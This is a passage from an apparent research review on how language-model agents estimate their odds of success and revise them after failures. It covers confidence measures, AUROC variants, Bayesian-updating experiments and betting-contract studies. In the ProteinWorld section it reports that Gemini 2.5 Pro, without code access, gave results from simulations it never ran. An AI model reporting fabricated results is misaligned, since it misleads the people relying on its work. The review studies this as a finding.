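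A choice between two equal prizes would remove the effect of risk aversion. The agent would choose between $1 if it completes the task and a known chance, such as 60%, of winning $1. The researcher would vary that chance until the agent switched, and the switching point would give the agent's implied odds of success.

Researchers can read token probabilities without asking the model a question. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. Calculating entropy takes almost no extra compute for a researcher who can run the model, but Li and colleagues had to leave out closed models because their developers don't provide the full probabilities.

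Entropy measures uncertainty about the next words, which may have little to do with whether the task succeeds. An agent choosing between two equally good search commands has high entropy, while one that repeats a failing command word for word may have almost none. Even so, low entropy predicted success better than stated odds did for Hathidara's untrained 7B model, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.52 in ALFWorld, 0.67 against 0.58 in TextWorld (text adventure games) and 0.81 against 0.46 in WebShop. Missing tags explain part of that gap, and stated odds did better than entropy once Hathidara trained the model to give them. Li and colleagues found that stated odds predicted success better than entropy at the end of the run for all five of their larger models on all three of their benchmarks.

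A researcher can tie token probabilities more closely to a task's outcome by asking about the outcome directly. In one method from *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), an assessor reads a customer-service agent's trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. The score is the probability of the token TRUE. Another method asks for a Yes or No guess and "the probability that this guess is correct". A guess of No with a probability of 0.9 means a 10% chance of success, so averaging the raw numbers counts confident forecasts of failure as confidence in success.

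A judge model can also infer an agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that were choosing laboratory experiments. From each piece of reasoning, the judge estimated how likely the model thought each option was to belong to the best design. These beliefs were not about the chance of finishing a task. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the model chose, and these correlated with the judge's estimates at 0.76. The judge often gave substantial probability to options the model didn't choose, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying the final choice. The method needs a judge call for every step and reasoning that the judge can read.

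Akke and colleagues also found that noisy readings can make a rational agent seem to overreact. Suppose an agent's real estimate stays at 60%, but a judge reads it as 70% at one step and 60% at the next. The agent seems to have dropped 10 points. In the regression that He and colleagues use for their martingale test, a rational forecaster's slope should be zero. With random reading errors it becomes:

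slope = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the real estimates + variance of the errors)

If the standard deviation is 20 points for real estimates and 10 points for reading errors, the slope is −100/500, or −0.2. The agent then appears to move a fifth of the way back toward the average after every departure from it. Stated odds have the same problem whenever a model gives different answers to the same question. A researcher can measure the error by asking on two forks at the same point, and then correct for it as Akke and colleagues did.

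### Whether asking changes the run

An agent that writes "20%" and rereads it at every later step might give up sooner than one that never wrote a number. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and measured how often it then used a tool instead of answering by itself. In all 18 pairings of an open model with a task, doubt led to more tool use than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The effect had little to do with whether the model could have answered unaided, so models often switched between using the tool and answering alone on the wrong problems. The researchers wrote the inserted sentences themselves, so an agent's own estimates could have a smaller effect.

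Asking a model for its confidence once seems fairly harmless. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight tasks with and without a request for confidence and found no change in accuracy. The request slightly changed the token probabilities of base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, but had no measurable effect on those of instruction-tuned models. The tone of the prompt mattered more, since some cues raised stated confidence while weakening its link to token probabilities. But these were single questions, and an agent in a long run may have dozens of earlier estimates in its context. Comparing success rates and numbers of steps on the same tasks with and without the question would show whether asking interferes with the work.

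### Which event, and with what budget

Two agents can both answer 60% and mean different things. The wordings below come from three groups of researchers.

| Source | Wording | Event | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hathidara | "THIS EPISODE will ultimately succeed" | Success of the current run | Not stated |
| Barkan and colleagues, during the run | "with your remaining tool calls" | Success of the current run | Stated |
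| Barkan and colleagues, after submission | "your edits have resolved the issue" | Finished repair is correct | None |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | "correctly solve this task in a single attempt" | Success of one attempt | One |
| Zhang and colleagues | "if you kept consulting this knowledge base" | Correct answer after continuing | "an unspecified number" |

Barkan and colleagues changed the event the agent was asked to predict when it submitted its work. If an agent's estimate rises from 70% to 85% at that point, the agent may have become more confident in its repair, or the rise may be due to the change of event.

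Zhang and colleagues allowed eight actions per question, but their forked prompt didn't say how many were left. Two agents that gave each search the same chance of success could therefore report very different odds if they assumed different numbers of remaining actions. Hathidara's live runs ended after 30 steps, a limit the prompt doesn't mention.

Sometimes an agent's reported confidence refers to a different event from the one researchers score it against. Li and colleagues treat the confidence reported at each step as uncertainty about that step, then test how well it predicts the final answer. In one of their examples, an agent searching for a headmaster who became an ambassador reported 70% and then 65% confidence while following a lead it soon dropped. They interpret these percentages as confidence in the abandoned lead, which would explain why the percentages predicted little about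 the final answer.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) makes the event explicit by breaking the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. A model links each smaller claim to evidence in the trajectory and gives it a probability, and these probabilities are then multiplied. The separate probabilities show which claim is in doubt, but their product can be wrong when the claims aren't independent, as it can for the steps of a chain.

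### Averages over unfinished tasks

The average estimate can fall after each failure even when no agent revises its estimate. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and 50 hard tasks, with a 10% chance. The agent knows which kind of task it has, gives the correct odds for the next attempt and never changes them. Each task ends at its first success.

| Failures so far | Easy tasks unfinished | Hard tasks unfinished | Mean stated odds |
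|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 40.5 | 0.13 |

The mean falls because the easy tasks finish and leave the sample. An agent that couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones should start at 45% on every task and revise to 23% after one failure and 13% after two. Its averages would be the same as those of the informed agent, which never revises its odds after a failure. Selection can also hide a revision in the wrong direction. If the informed agent raised its odds by 5 points after every failure, its averages would still fall, from 45% to 28% to 23%.

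Following the same runs from the start shows how the two agents differ. In runs that fail at least twice, the informed agent's mean is 0.13 at every point, while the uninformed agent's falls from 0.45 to 0.23 to 0.13. This comparison is useful only for measuring change. It can't be used to judge whether the opening forecasts were too high, because the group includes only runs whose first attempt failed.

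Barkan and colleagues carried forward the last estimate from each finished run. If an agent submitted after 30 calls, its estimate at call 30 also counted for calls 31 to 70. In the example above, this would keep the average at 0.45 and correctly show that no agent had revised its estimate. However, later averages increasingly consist of old estimates. If 80% of the runs are over by call 40, a 20-point fall in the remaining runs moves the average by only 4 points.

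### Four versions of AUROC

AUROC has a similar problem. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the informed agent's odds for the first attempt have an AUROC of 0.85. That score comes entirely from separating easy tasks from hard ones, because on any single task the agent gives the same odds whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

The number of steps can also inflate the score. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, succeeding after 10 steps and failing after 30, and lowers its estimate by one point per step whatever happens. The two runs have identical estimates at any given step, but comparing all their steps gives an AUROC of 0.83 because the failed run contains many late steps with low estimates.

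Hathidara separates these effects by computing AUROC in four ways that differ in which steps they compare. Each step is labeled with the outcome of its run. The figures are for the untrained 7B agent on 128 live ALFWorld tasks. The last column ranks steps by their number instead of the agent's estimate, with earlier steps ranked higher.

| Version | Steps compared | Stated odds | Step number alone |
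|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Between-task | As pooled, but with each estimate replaced by the task's average | 0.88 | Not reported |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed runs of the same task | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Depth-matched within-task | As within-task, but only at the same step number | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The agent's odds have a pooled score of 0.74, but the step number scores higher. The agent is good at ranking whole tasks but only modestly able to tell a good run from a bad one. The depth-matched score, which has a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.72, is the relevant one for an agent partway through a task. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires several runs per task and only tasks with both successes and failures count, which left 20 of the 128.

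Output length also helps predict success. On recorded runs with one attempt per task, Hathidara predicted success from step number and output length alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld and 0.80 in WebShop. Even after training, stated odds beat this baseline only in WebShop. A pooled AUROC of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can foresee failure, unless the researcher also reports how well the length of the run predicts success.

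Using only the first three steps removes most of the effect of depth, and the step number alone scored 0.50 on those steps. But an agent has rarely failed several times by its third step, so a study of repeated failure has to use later steps and match them by depth.

### A sound protocol

A study of revision should track an agent's estimates by the number of failures so far, rather than by the share of the run completed. Li and colleagues report estimates at points such as 50% of a run, as do Kaddour and colleagues, but nobody can identify those points until the run is over. The halfway point is step 6 in a 12-step success and step 40 in an 80-step failure, and the agent may have failed once by the first point and ten times by the second. Li and colleagues also had to exclude runs of fewer than 11 steps, which probably removed many of the easier tasks. For a coding agent, the researcher could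 define a failure in advance as a test run that doesn't pass, and ask for the odds just before and just after each one.

Asking the agent for its odds in a forked copy of the run keeps the question from affecting the run itself. The question should name the event and give the number of attempts left, and its wording should stay the same throughout. The main result is then how the agent's stated odds change from one failure to the next within each run.

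An agent's odds could still fall during a run because time is passing, since each step shrinks the budget. Comparing runs at the same step but with different numbers of failures controls for this. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison possible by having a search tool fail from the start in some runs and only from the third result in others. They also used a time-matched comparison for decisions to stop, and tested it on simulated agents whose rules they knew. One simulated agent always answered at its sixth action and ignored its results. A simple comparison of long and short failure streaks gave it a score of +0.50, as if it were responding to evidence, but the comparison at a fixed step correctly gave it zero.

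The faults should include some that clear and some that persist, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. An agent can't tell which kind it faces until the results differ, so its odds should be the same for both until then.

The last requirement is to measure what continuing and stopping would yield. Zhang and colleagues used the outcome of the recorded run as the value of continuing. For the value of stopping, they replayed the same history, told the agent to answer at once and checked the answer. The agents answered at once as told at 89–98% of decision points. One recorded run gives only a success or a failure, so an accurate value for a single decision point needs many continuations, as in Shen and colleagues' coding experiment. Even with 30 continuations, the standard error is about 8 percentage points if the true chance of success is 30%.

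The value of continuing also depends on what the agent would do next. An agent that has found the answer but keeps searching until its budget runs out gains nothing by continuing, even though an agent that stopped to answer could have succeeded from the same point. To test whether success was still possible, a second agent could continue from that point, or the same agent could continue with a firm instruction to answer before the budget runs out.

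## How language models update on evidence that arrives in sequence

An agent that barely lowers its odds after five failed tests may be misjudging its own ability, or it may be poor at revising estimates of any kind. Tests with coins, patients and invented proteins help separate these explanations, because the evidence is not about the model and researchers can often calculate the right answer. Recent models revise their estimates almost perfectly when they reason at length about a fully described problem. In most other conditions, they sometimes revise too much and sometimes too little.

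### Coin flips

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed models 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. The coins had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of landing heads. With a uniform prior, the correct probability that the next flip lands heads, after h heads in t flips, is (1 + h)/(2 + t). If no flip has landed heads, this is 1/(t + 2), the same formula as for an agent that has failed all t attempts.

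The seven open models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and those of the larger models often went too far toward 0 or 100%.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the overshoot. The researchers told the model to "Predict the next flip" and took the probability it gave to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction is heads every time. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" and still have the right estimate of the bias.

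In another test, models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but they didn't reliably turn that into an accurate forecast of the user's rating for a new film. An agent with the same weakness could conclude that its search tool is probably broken and still expect the next search to work.

### How much evidence an estimate stands for

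One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. One more tail should lower the first estimate to 40% but the second only to 49%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models make this distinction. They gave each model some old evidence, added 16 new flips, and fitted a formula to its final estimates:

final estimate = c + a × (share of heads in old flips) + S × (share of heads in new flips)

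The *weight* of the old evidence, 16 × a/S, is the number of new flips it is worth. For an ideal observer, this equals the number of old flips. The old flips were either written out as a sequence or summarized as counts in a sentence, and this choice should not affect their weight. Across nine open models, 64 old flips were worth between 20 and 53 new flips when written out and between 9 and 151 when given as counts. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

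Suppose 75% of the 64 old flips were heads and only 25% of the 16 new ones were. Ignoring the prior, the estimated chance of heads should fall from 75% to 65%.

| Weight given to the 64 old flips | Estimate after 16 new flips |
|---|---|
| 9 | 43% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 64 (correct) | 65% |
| 151 | 70% |

This matters for agents because a harness may replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. Even if the summary has the right counts, the agent may abandon a well-supported estimate too quickly or hold on to it too long, depending on the model.

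Layout also mattered. When Li, Wu and colleagues added the new flips to the end of the old line instead of starting a new one, the flips had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's next prediction. The same model, asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, also never revised a rate that a source had reported. Five other models did revise it, but they gave it as much weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 flips. An agent told in its instructions that a tool is reliable could be just as slow to doubt the tool.

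Most of these errors disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Three of the open models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then weighted 64 flips as if they were 58 to 67, whether the flips were given as counts or as a sequence. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that models re-estimate each time from the text in their context rather than keeping a running tally of evidence. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of about 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the sequence. A harness might therefore get more accurate odds from an agent by asking it to count its attempts and failures first, though a miscount would make the answer less accurate.

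### Reasoning and code

More complicated evidence gives a similar result. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built ProteinWorld, a game in which a model has to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes how each class affects the results of six possible experiments. In each of six rounds, the model chooses an experiment, sees the result and revises its probabilities. They also had models play Twenty Questions about animals. That game has no outside standard for the right probabilities, so they checked each model's conclusions against its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal.

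Without reasoning, all five open models soon departed from Bayes' rule in both games. By the end, an ideal Bayesian player that chose its own experiments or questions gave the true answer a probability over 30 percentage points higher than the models did. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer in ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout. Most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic. A harder version of the game required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this requirement, but without a way to run code it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

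So current models can do the mathematics of updating, but the ProteinWorld prompt supplied every input that Bayes' rule needs. When a coding agent's test fails, the agent has to estimate for itself how likely that failure would be if the repair were nearly right, and how likely if the whole approach were wrong. If either estimate is bad, correct arithmetic won't fix it.

Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities can contradict one another, for example by giving 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most models broke each of the consistency rules tested in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the share of scenarios with violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Forked questions avoid influencing the run, but they may bring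 back some of this inconsistency because they hide the agent's earlier answers.

### Entrenchment and over-reaction

Two groups of researchers applied the martingale test, which checks whether a model's current estimate predicts its next revision, and got opposite results. In one study, He et al. had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. Another model judged how strongly the reasoning favoured a conclusion at each step. When models reasoned alone, the current estimate and the next revision were positively related in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and topic, so estimates tended to become more extreme. The researchers call this *entrenchment*.

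The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.10 means that estimates of 20% and 80% move 6 points further apart with each step of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. On forecasting questions, combinations with higher slopes also had worse Brier scores.

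Akke and colleagues found over-reaction instead, in five frontier models that were choosing laboratory experiments. The slopes stayed negative after the researchers corrected for noise in their readings. A second measure compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, and for a Bayesian the two are equal on average. A model whose estimate swings from 50% to 80% and back has moved a long way without becoming any less uncertain. By this measure, the models' beliefs moved too much at every step, and the first revision was about three times as large as the average later one. The pattern was the same when the prompt replaced the chemicals with unrelated words, such as names of cars and trees.

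These findings probably conflict because the models that He and colleagues studied received no new facts between steps and only elaborated on a first impression, whereas the laboratory models received fresh results in every round. Akke and colleagues explain the conflict in much the same way. Noise can't explain it, because random reading errors push the slope down and would have hidden some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. A failing agent both reasons without new facts and receives fresh results. Its estimate could drift back toward its initial optimism while it reasons about an error, then drop too far when the next error arrives. Asking the agent for its odds before and after each stretch of reasoning, and after each result, would show whether this happens.

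The laboratory models also kept choosing experiments similar to those already in their context, even though 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. For models with access to a statistical tool, removing the list of past experiments from the prompt made their choices more varied. An agent could therefore sharply lower its estimated odds of success after a failure and still make nearly the same attempt again.

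### Good news and bad news

Some models seem to learn more from success than from failure. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 choose between pairs of slot machines. They explained its choices with a standard model of learning, in which the expected value V of a machine moves part of the way toward each result r:

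new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α is 0 if a result leaves the player's estimate unchanged and 1 if the result replaces it. The best fit had a rate of 0.86 for results that were better than expected and 0.08 for results that were worse. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the estimate starts at 0.50. With those rates, five losses lower the estimate only to 0.33, and one win then raises it to 0.91. Under a uniform prior, the same results should take the estimate to 0.14 and then to 0.25.

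The asymmetry reversed for machines the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else. The second result is a reason to worry about agents, because their failures come from their own choices. Seven other models of the time also updated asymmetrically.

However, the fitted rates are not direct evidence of irrational optimism. A Bayesian player's learning rate falls as evidence accumulates, and *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that fitting constant rates to such a player can make it look biased toward good news. The same artefact can reverse the apparent bias for options the player didn't choose.

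Later models also respond weakly to losses. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek search for gold on two planets that each paid out 25% of the time. At the least random setting, GPT-4.1 switched planets after 9% of its losses, and the other two after 3%. Under a uniform prior, a player that has lost once on one planet and never tried the other should estimate a 1/3 chance of gold on the first and 1/2 on the second, so it should switch. Staying did not lower the models' expected winnings because the planets were equally good, but the models could not have known that at the start.

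The researchers explain this by slow learning combined with near-deterministic choice. But a model that just repeats its last answer would look much the same, and their analysis had no term for habit. The models also had to answer in a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Because the researchers fitted a single learning rate to each player, their results don't show whether these models still learn more from wins than from losses.

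In a medical test, a language model changed its estimates more after bad news than after good news. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the model's earlier assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matching improvements lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because low estimates have little room to fall. After adjusting for this, bad news still had more effect when the changes were moderate or strong, but good news had slightly more effect when they were slight. Bad news always means a higher number in this task, so the model may have raised numbers more readily than it lowered them. For an agent estimating its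 odds of success, bad news means a lower number, so good news could have the larger effect.

Zeng and Zhang also kept the medical evidence fixed and raised the earlier assessment from 10% to 90%, which raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. An earlier assessment can reasonably have some influence if it reflects information that is no longer in view. But when the model saw its own actual earlier assessment, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. The model was already poor at the task, with an AUROC of about 0.54, but the average error also grew in the seven other models they tested. An agent that repeatedly states its odds of success in one conversation may anchor on its first answer in the same way.

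### Words, long conversations and hidden disagreement

Most evidence that agents see is verbal, such as an error message or a reviewer's comment, and has no exact posterior to compare an agent's confidence against. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models questions along with helpful, misleading or irrelevant explanations. Helpful explanations raised confidence, as they should. On school mathematics problems, misleading explanations also raised GPT-3.5's average confidence, from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On science questions, passages about unrelated topics lowered GPT-4o's confidence from 93% to 86%, though they should have had no effect. A fluent but wrong diagnosis of a bug might likewise raise an agent's estimate of its odds of success when the evidence calls for lowering it.

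How much a model updates also depends on the source of verbal evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to their own first answer, but lose too much confidence in it when advice contradicts it. The same model can therefore seem to update too little or too much, depending on whether a study supplies criticism.

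The length of an interaction also affects the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the belief updates of Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games with the correct updates. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. Correct updates often shrink as evidence accumulates, but the comparison allows for that, so the model was under-reacting. The laboratory models also revised their estimates much more at the start than later. Researchers who study only the first few results are therefore more likely to find over-reaction than those who follow long runs. This matters for agents because a fifth failure may come after dozens of steps.

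Two measures of the same model's beliefs can conflict. After 64 coin flips, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next outcome followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it follows exactly. Its stated estimate of the coin's bias had a slope of 0.02, so the flips strongly affected its predictions but barely affected what it reported. This discrepancy matters less for the frontier models that Akke and colleagues studied, because their stated beliefs largely agreed with those implied by their choices, and both shifted too much in response to evidence.

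### Training a model to update

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can correct these errors. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. Over the rounds, it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B with an ideal Bayesian assistant.

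| Training | Agreement with the ideal assistant |
|---|---|
| None on this task | Near chance (33%) |
| The user's true choices | 69% |
| The ideal assistant's recommendations | 84% |

Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations gave the best results, even though they are sometimes wrong, especially before the assistant has seen many choices. A plausible reason is that its recommendations show what to conclude from the evidence so far, while the true choices depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed.

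The researchers also used probes, simple formulas that read information from a model's internal activity. Both trained versions held estimates of the user's preferences, and those of the Bayesian-trained version were more accurate. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers copied the Bayesian-trained version's estimates into it, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the Bayesian-trained version's. Better updating therefore required both a more accurate estimate and a better way of turning it into a choice. These results come from one narrow task with numerical evidence, which is very different from judging whether a software repair will work.

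### Which errors make an agent persist or quit

Several of these errors would leave an agent too hopeful after repeated failures. The agent could learn more from successes than from failures, treat a reported success rate as fixed, under-react to evidence late in a long run, or reason its way back to an optimistic first estimate. Other errors would make it quit too soon, such as over-reacting to its first results, pushing its estimates to extremes, or giving too much weight to criticism. Over-reaction can also prolong a run, because one partial success may restore most of the agent's confidence.

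The size of an error matters as much as its direction. In the earlier example of a search tool that may be broken, each failure should halve the odds that the tool works. An agent that gives failures half their proper weight divides the odds by 1.41 instead, and one that gives them double weight divides them by four.

| Weight given to each failure | Failures before stopping | Average points earned |
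|---|---|---|
| Double | 3 | 0.54 |
| Correct | 5 | 0.57 |
| Half | 9 | 0.53 |
| One ninth | 40 | 0.03 |

Errors of a factor of two do this agent little harm. It would search 40 times before giving up only if it gave each failure about a ninth of its proper weight. In the nine-model coin comparison, old evidence received at most 2.4 times its proper weight, except in special cases, such as when Llama 3.1 8B ignored flips at the end of an old line of flips.

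A starting estimate that is too high can also delay stopping. If the agent begins 99% sure that the tool works, instead of 80%, it should stop only after ten failed searches, even if it weighs every failure correctly.

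## Experiments in which a model sees its own record of wins and losses

Coin flips can only show whether a model revises estimates in general. To test whether a model revises its estimate of its own ability, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row to write short Python programs. Each contract paid $1 if the program passed all its tests and charged $1 if it didn't. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program had passed and how much it had earned in total. Everything stayed in its context for later offers, so it could see its own record of successes and failures.

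### Nine contracts

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python exercises. Barkan, Black and Sourbut picked out 271 that all their models solved and 193 that none of them solved. From these they built 512 (2⁹) sequences of nine tasks, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The next task was therefore solvable exactly half the time after any record of wins and losses, including a losing streak. However, a model could learn from the record as a whole that it could solve only half of the tasks it was offered.

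In a separate test on all 1,140 tasks, without seeing a record of wins and losses, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although the prompt warned that a failure would be "a very costly mistake". In the contract experiment, every model's mean stated odds of success were still above 50% at the ninth contract.

A model that learns from its record can still have an average estimate above 50%. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier attempts. If it accepts eight contracts and wins four, its estimate for the ninth should be (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. If the same record lowers its estimate only to 78%, it is giving its opening estimate the weight of 112 attempts. A selective model also sees a higher win rate than it would across all contracts, because it learns the results only of those it accepts.

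All the models had read an instruction that an earlier failure on an accepted contract meant "you were overconfident and should be more judicious". GPT-4.1 still barely changed its stated odds or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated odds fell modestly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of its offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

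### Higher profit from the same foresight

Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, as measured by AUROC, and the other models that earned more got only slightly better. Profit can rise anyway. For example, a hypothetical model receives 100 contracts, half of them solvable, and accepts any that it gives at least a 75% chance of success. After some losses, it lowers all its estimates by 10 percentage points.

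| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the 50 contracts it rates higher (35 solvable) | 90% | 80% |
| Odds on the 50 contracts it rates lower (15 solvable) | 80% | 70% |
| Contracts accepted | 100 | 50 |
| Successes and failures | 50 and 50 | 35 and 15 |
| Profit | $0 | $20 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model ranks the contracts the same way as before, but the lower-rated half now falls below its cut-off. The odds it gives are still 25 points too high on average. A bet of $1 against $1 breaks even at 50%, and the model's cut-off is higher than that, so its caution offsets its overconfidence and it makes money. With other stakes, the two errors might not cancel out.

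The same arithmetic applies to an agent deciding whether to retry. A 10-point drop in its estimated odds of success can stop it from retrying if the estimate was just above its cut-off, while a drop from 95% to 76% would not change the decision of the model in the table.

### One choice, worked through

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether each model's choices made sense given the odds it stated. They assumed that a model attaches some value, or utility, to each level of total profit. Write u(w) for the utility of having earned w dollars. At its cut-off p, the model is indifferent:

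p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale. The equation then gives the utility of every other profit in turn. In the earlier example, where the model has no profit so far and a cut-off of 70%, u(−1) is −2.33. Such a model would treat three offers as follows.

| Stated odds | Expected profit | Expected utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +$0.30 | −0.17 | Decline |
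| 70% | +$0.40 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | +$0.60 | +0.33 | Accept |

A risk-neutral model would accept all three tasks. Suppose the third task really has a 50% chance of success. The expected profit is then zero and the expected utility is 0.5 − 1.17, or −0.67, so the model should have declined. The model chose correctly given its own estimate of the odds, but lost out because that estimate was wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut conclude the same about all their models. Nelson and Narens's framework would class this as a failure of monitoring rather than control.

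The analysis doesn't fully support that conclusion. It checked that utility rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but no model could have failed this check. The equation makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the dollar before it, which is positive for any cut-off p between 0 and 1. The only other support is the finding that each model kept to a cut-off, which is easy for a model that accepts nearly everything.

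Cut-offs as high as 70% are also hard to explain as a dislike of losing money. If that cut-off applied at every level of profit, each dollar would be worth three sevenths as much as the one before. If the next dollar won is worth 1, even unlimited winnings would be worth no more than 1.75, while losing a dollar would take away 2.33. The model would therefore turn down a coin toss that cost $1 on tails and paid $1 million on heads. More likely, the models were following the prompt's advice to decline doubtful contracts, or treating their own estimates as too high. For example, a model that was indifferent to risk but treated its "70%" as an even chance would make the same choices.

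In the fitted utilities, most models had a fairly constant aversion to risk until they had lost more than $2, and a weaker one after that. People also often gamble more readily when they are behind. An agent that does this could keep trying after repeated failures even if it had correctly lowered its estimated odds of success.

### Do stated odds guide choices?

The penalty in the contract experiment was always $1, so the close match between odds and decisions can't show that a model weighs its odds against how much it could lose.

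In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, as in the contracts, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence didn't change.

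The mismatch was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode had a mean stated confidence of 76%, far below the break-even point, and its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 12% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek's decisions with those given by applying the break-even rule to its stated confidence, its penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.61 to −0.03.

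There is also evidence that confidence affects choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models for their confidence in answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again and let the models decline to answer. Stated confidence predicted which questions each model would decline, even after accounting for its token probabilities. Because the two requests were separate, the format of the reply can't explain this link, though it might explain the one in the contract experiment. In one of the models, strengthening an internal signal of confidence made it decline less often, and weakening the signal made it decline more often.

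The two results are compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues also found that models adjusted when the prompt explicitly told them to decline below a given level of confidence. Models seem able to apply a given cut-off but poor at working one out from a penalty. So a model's stated odds probably reflect something that influences its choices, without being the exact number it acts on. For an agent that keeps retrying, a harness that compares the agent's stated odds with a fixed cut-off may work better than one that only gives the agent the penalty for each attempt.

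### From nine contracts to one stuck task

Each contract is a new task, so failing one is evidence about the next only because it reflects the model's general ability. Five failures on the same bug are much stronger evidence about the next attempt, because they also show that this bug is hard. GPT-4.1 might therefore ignore its record on unrelated contracts and still recognise when a repair is unlikely to succeed. The tasks were also unusually clear-cut, because the sequences excluded the 676 exercises that some models solved and others failed.

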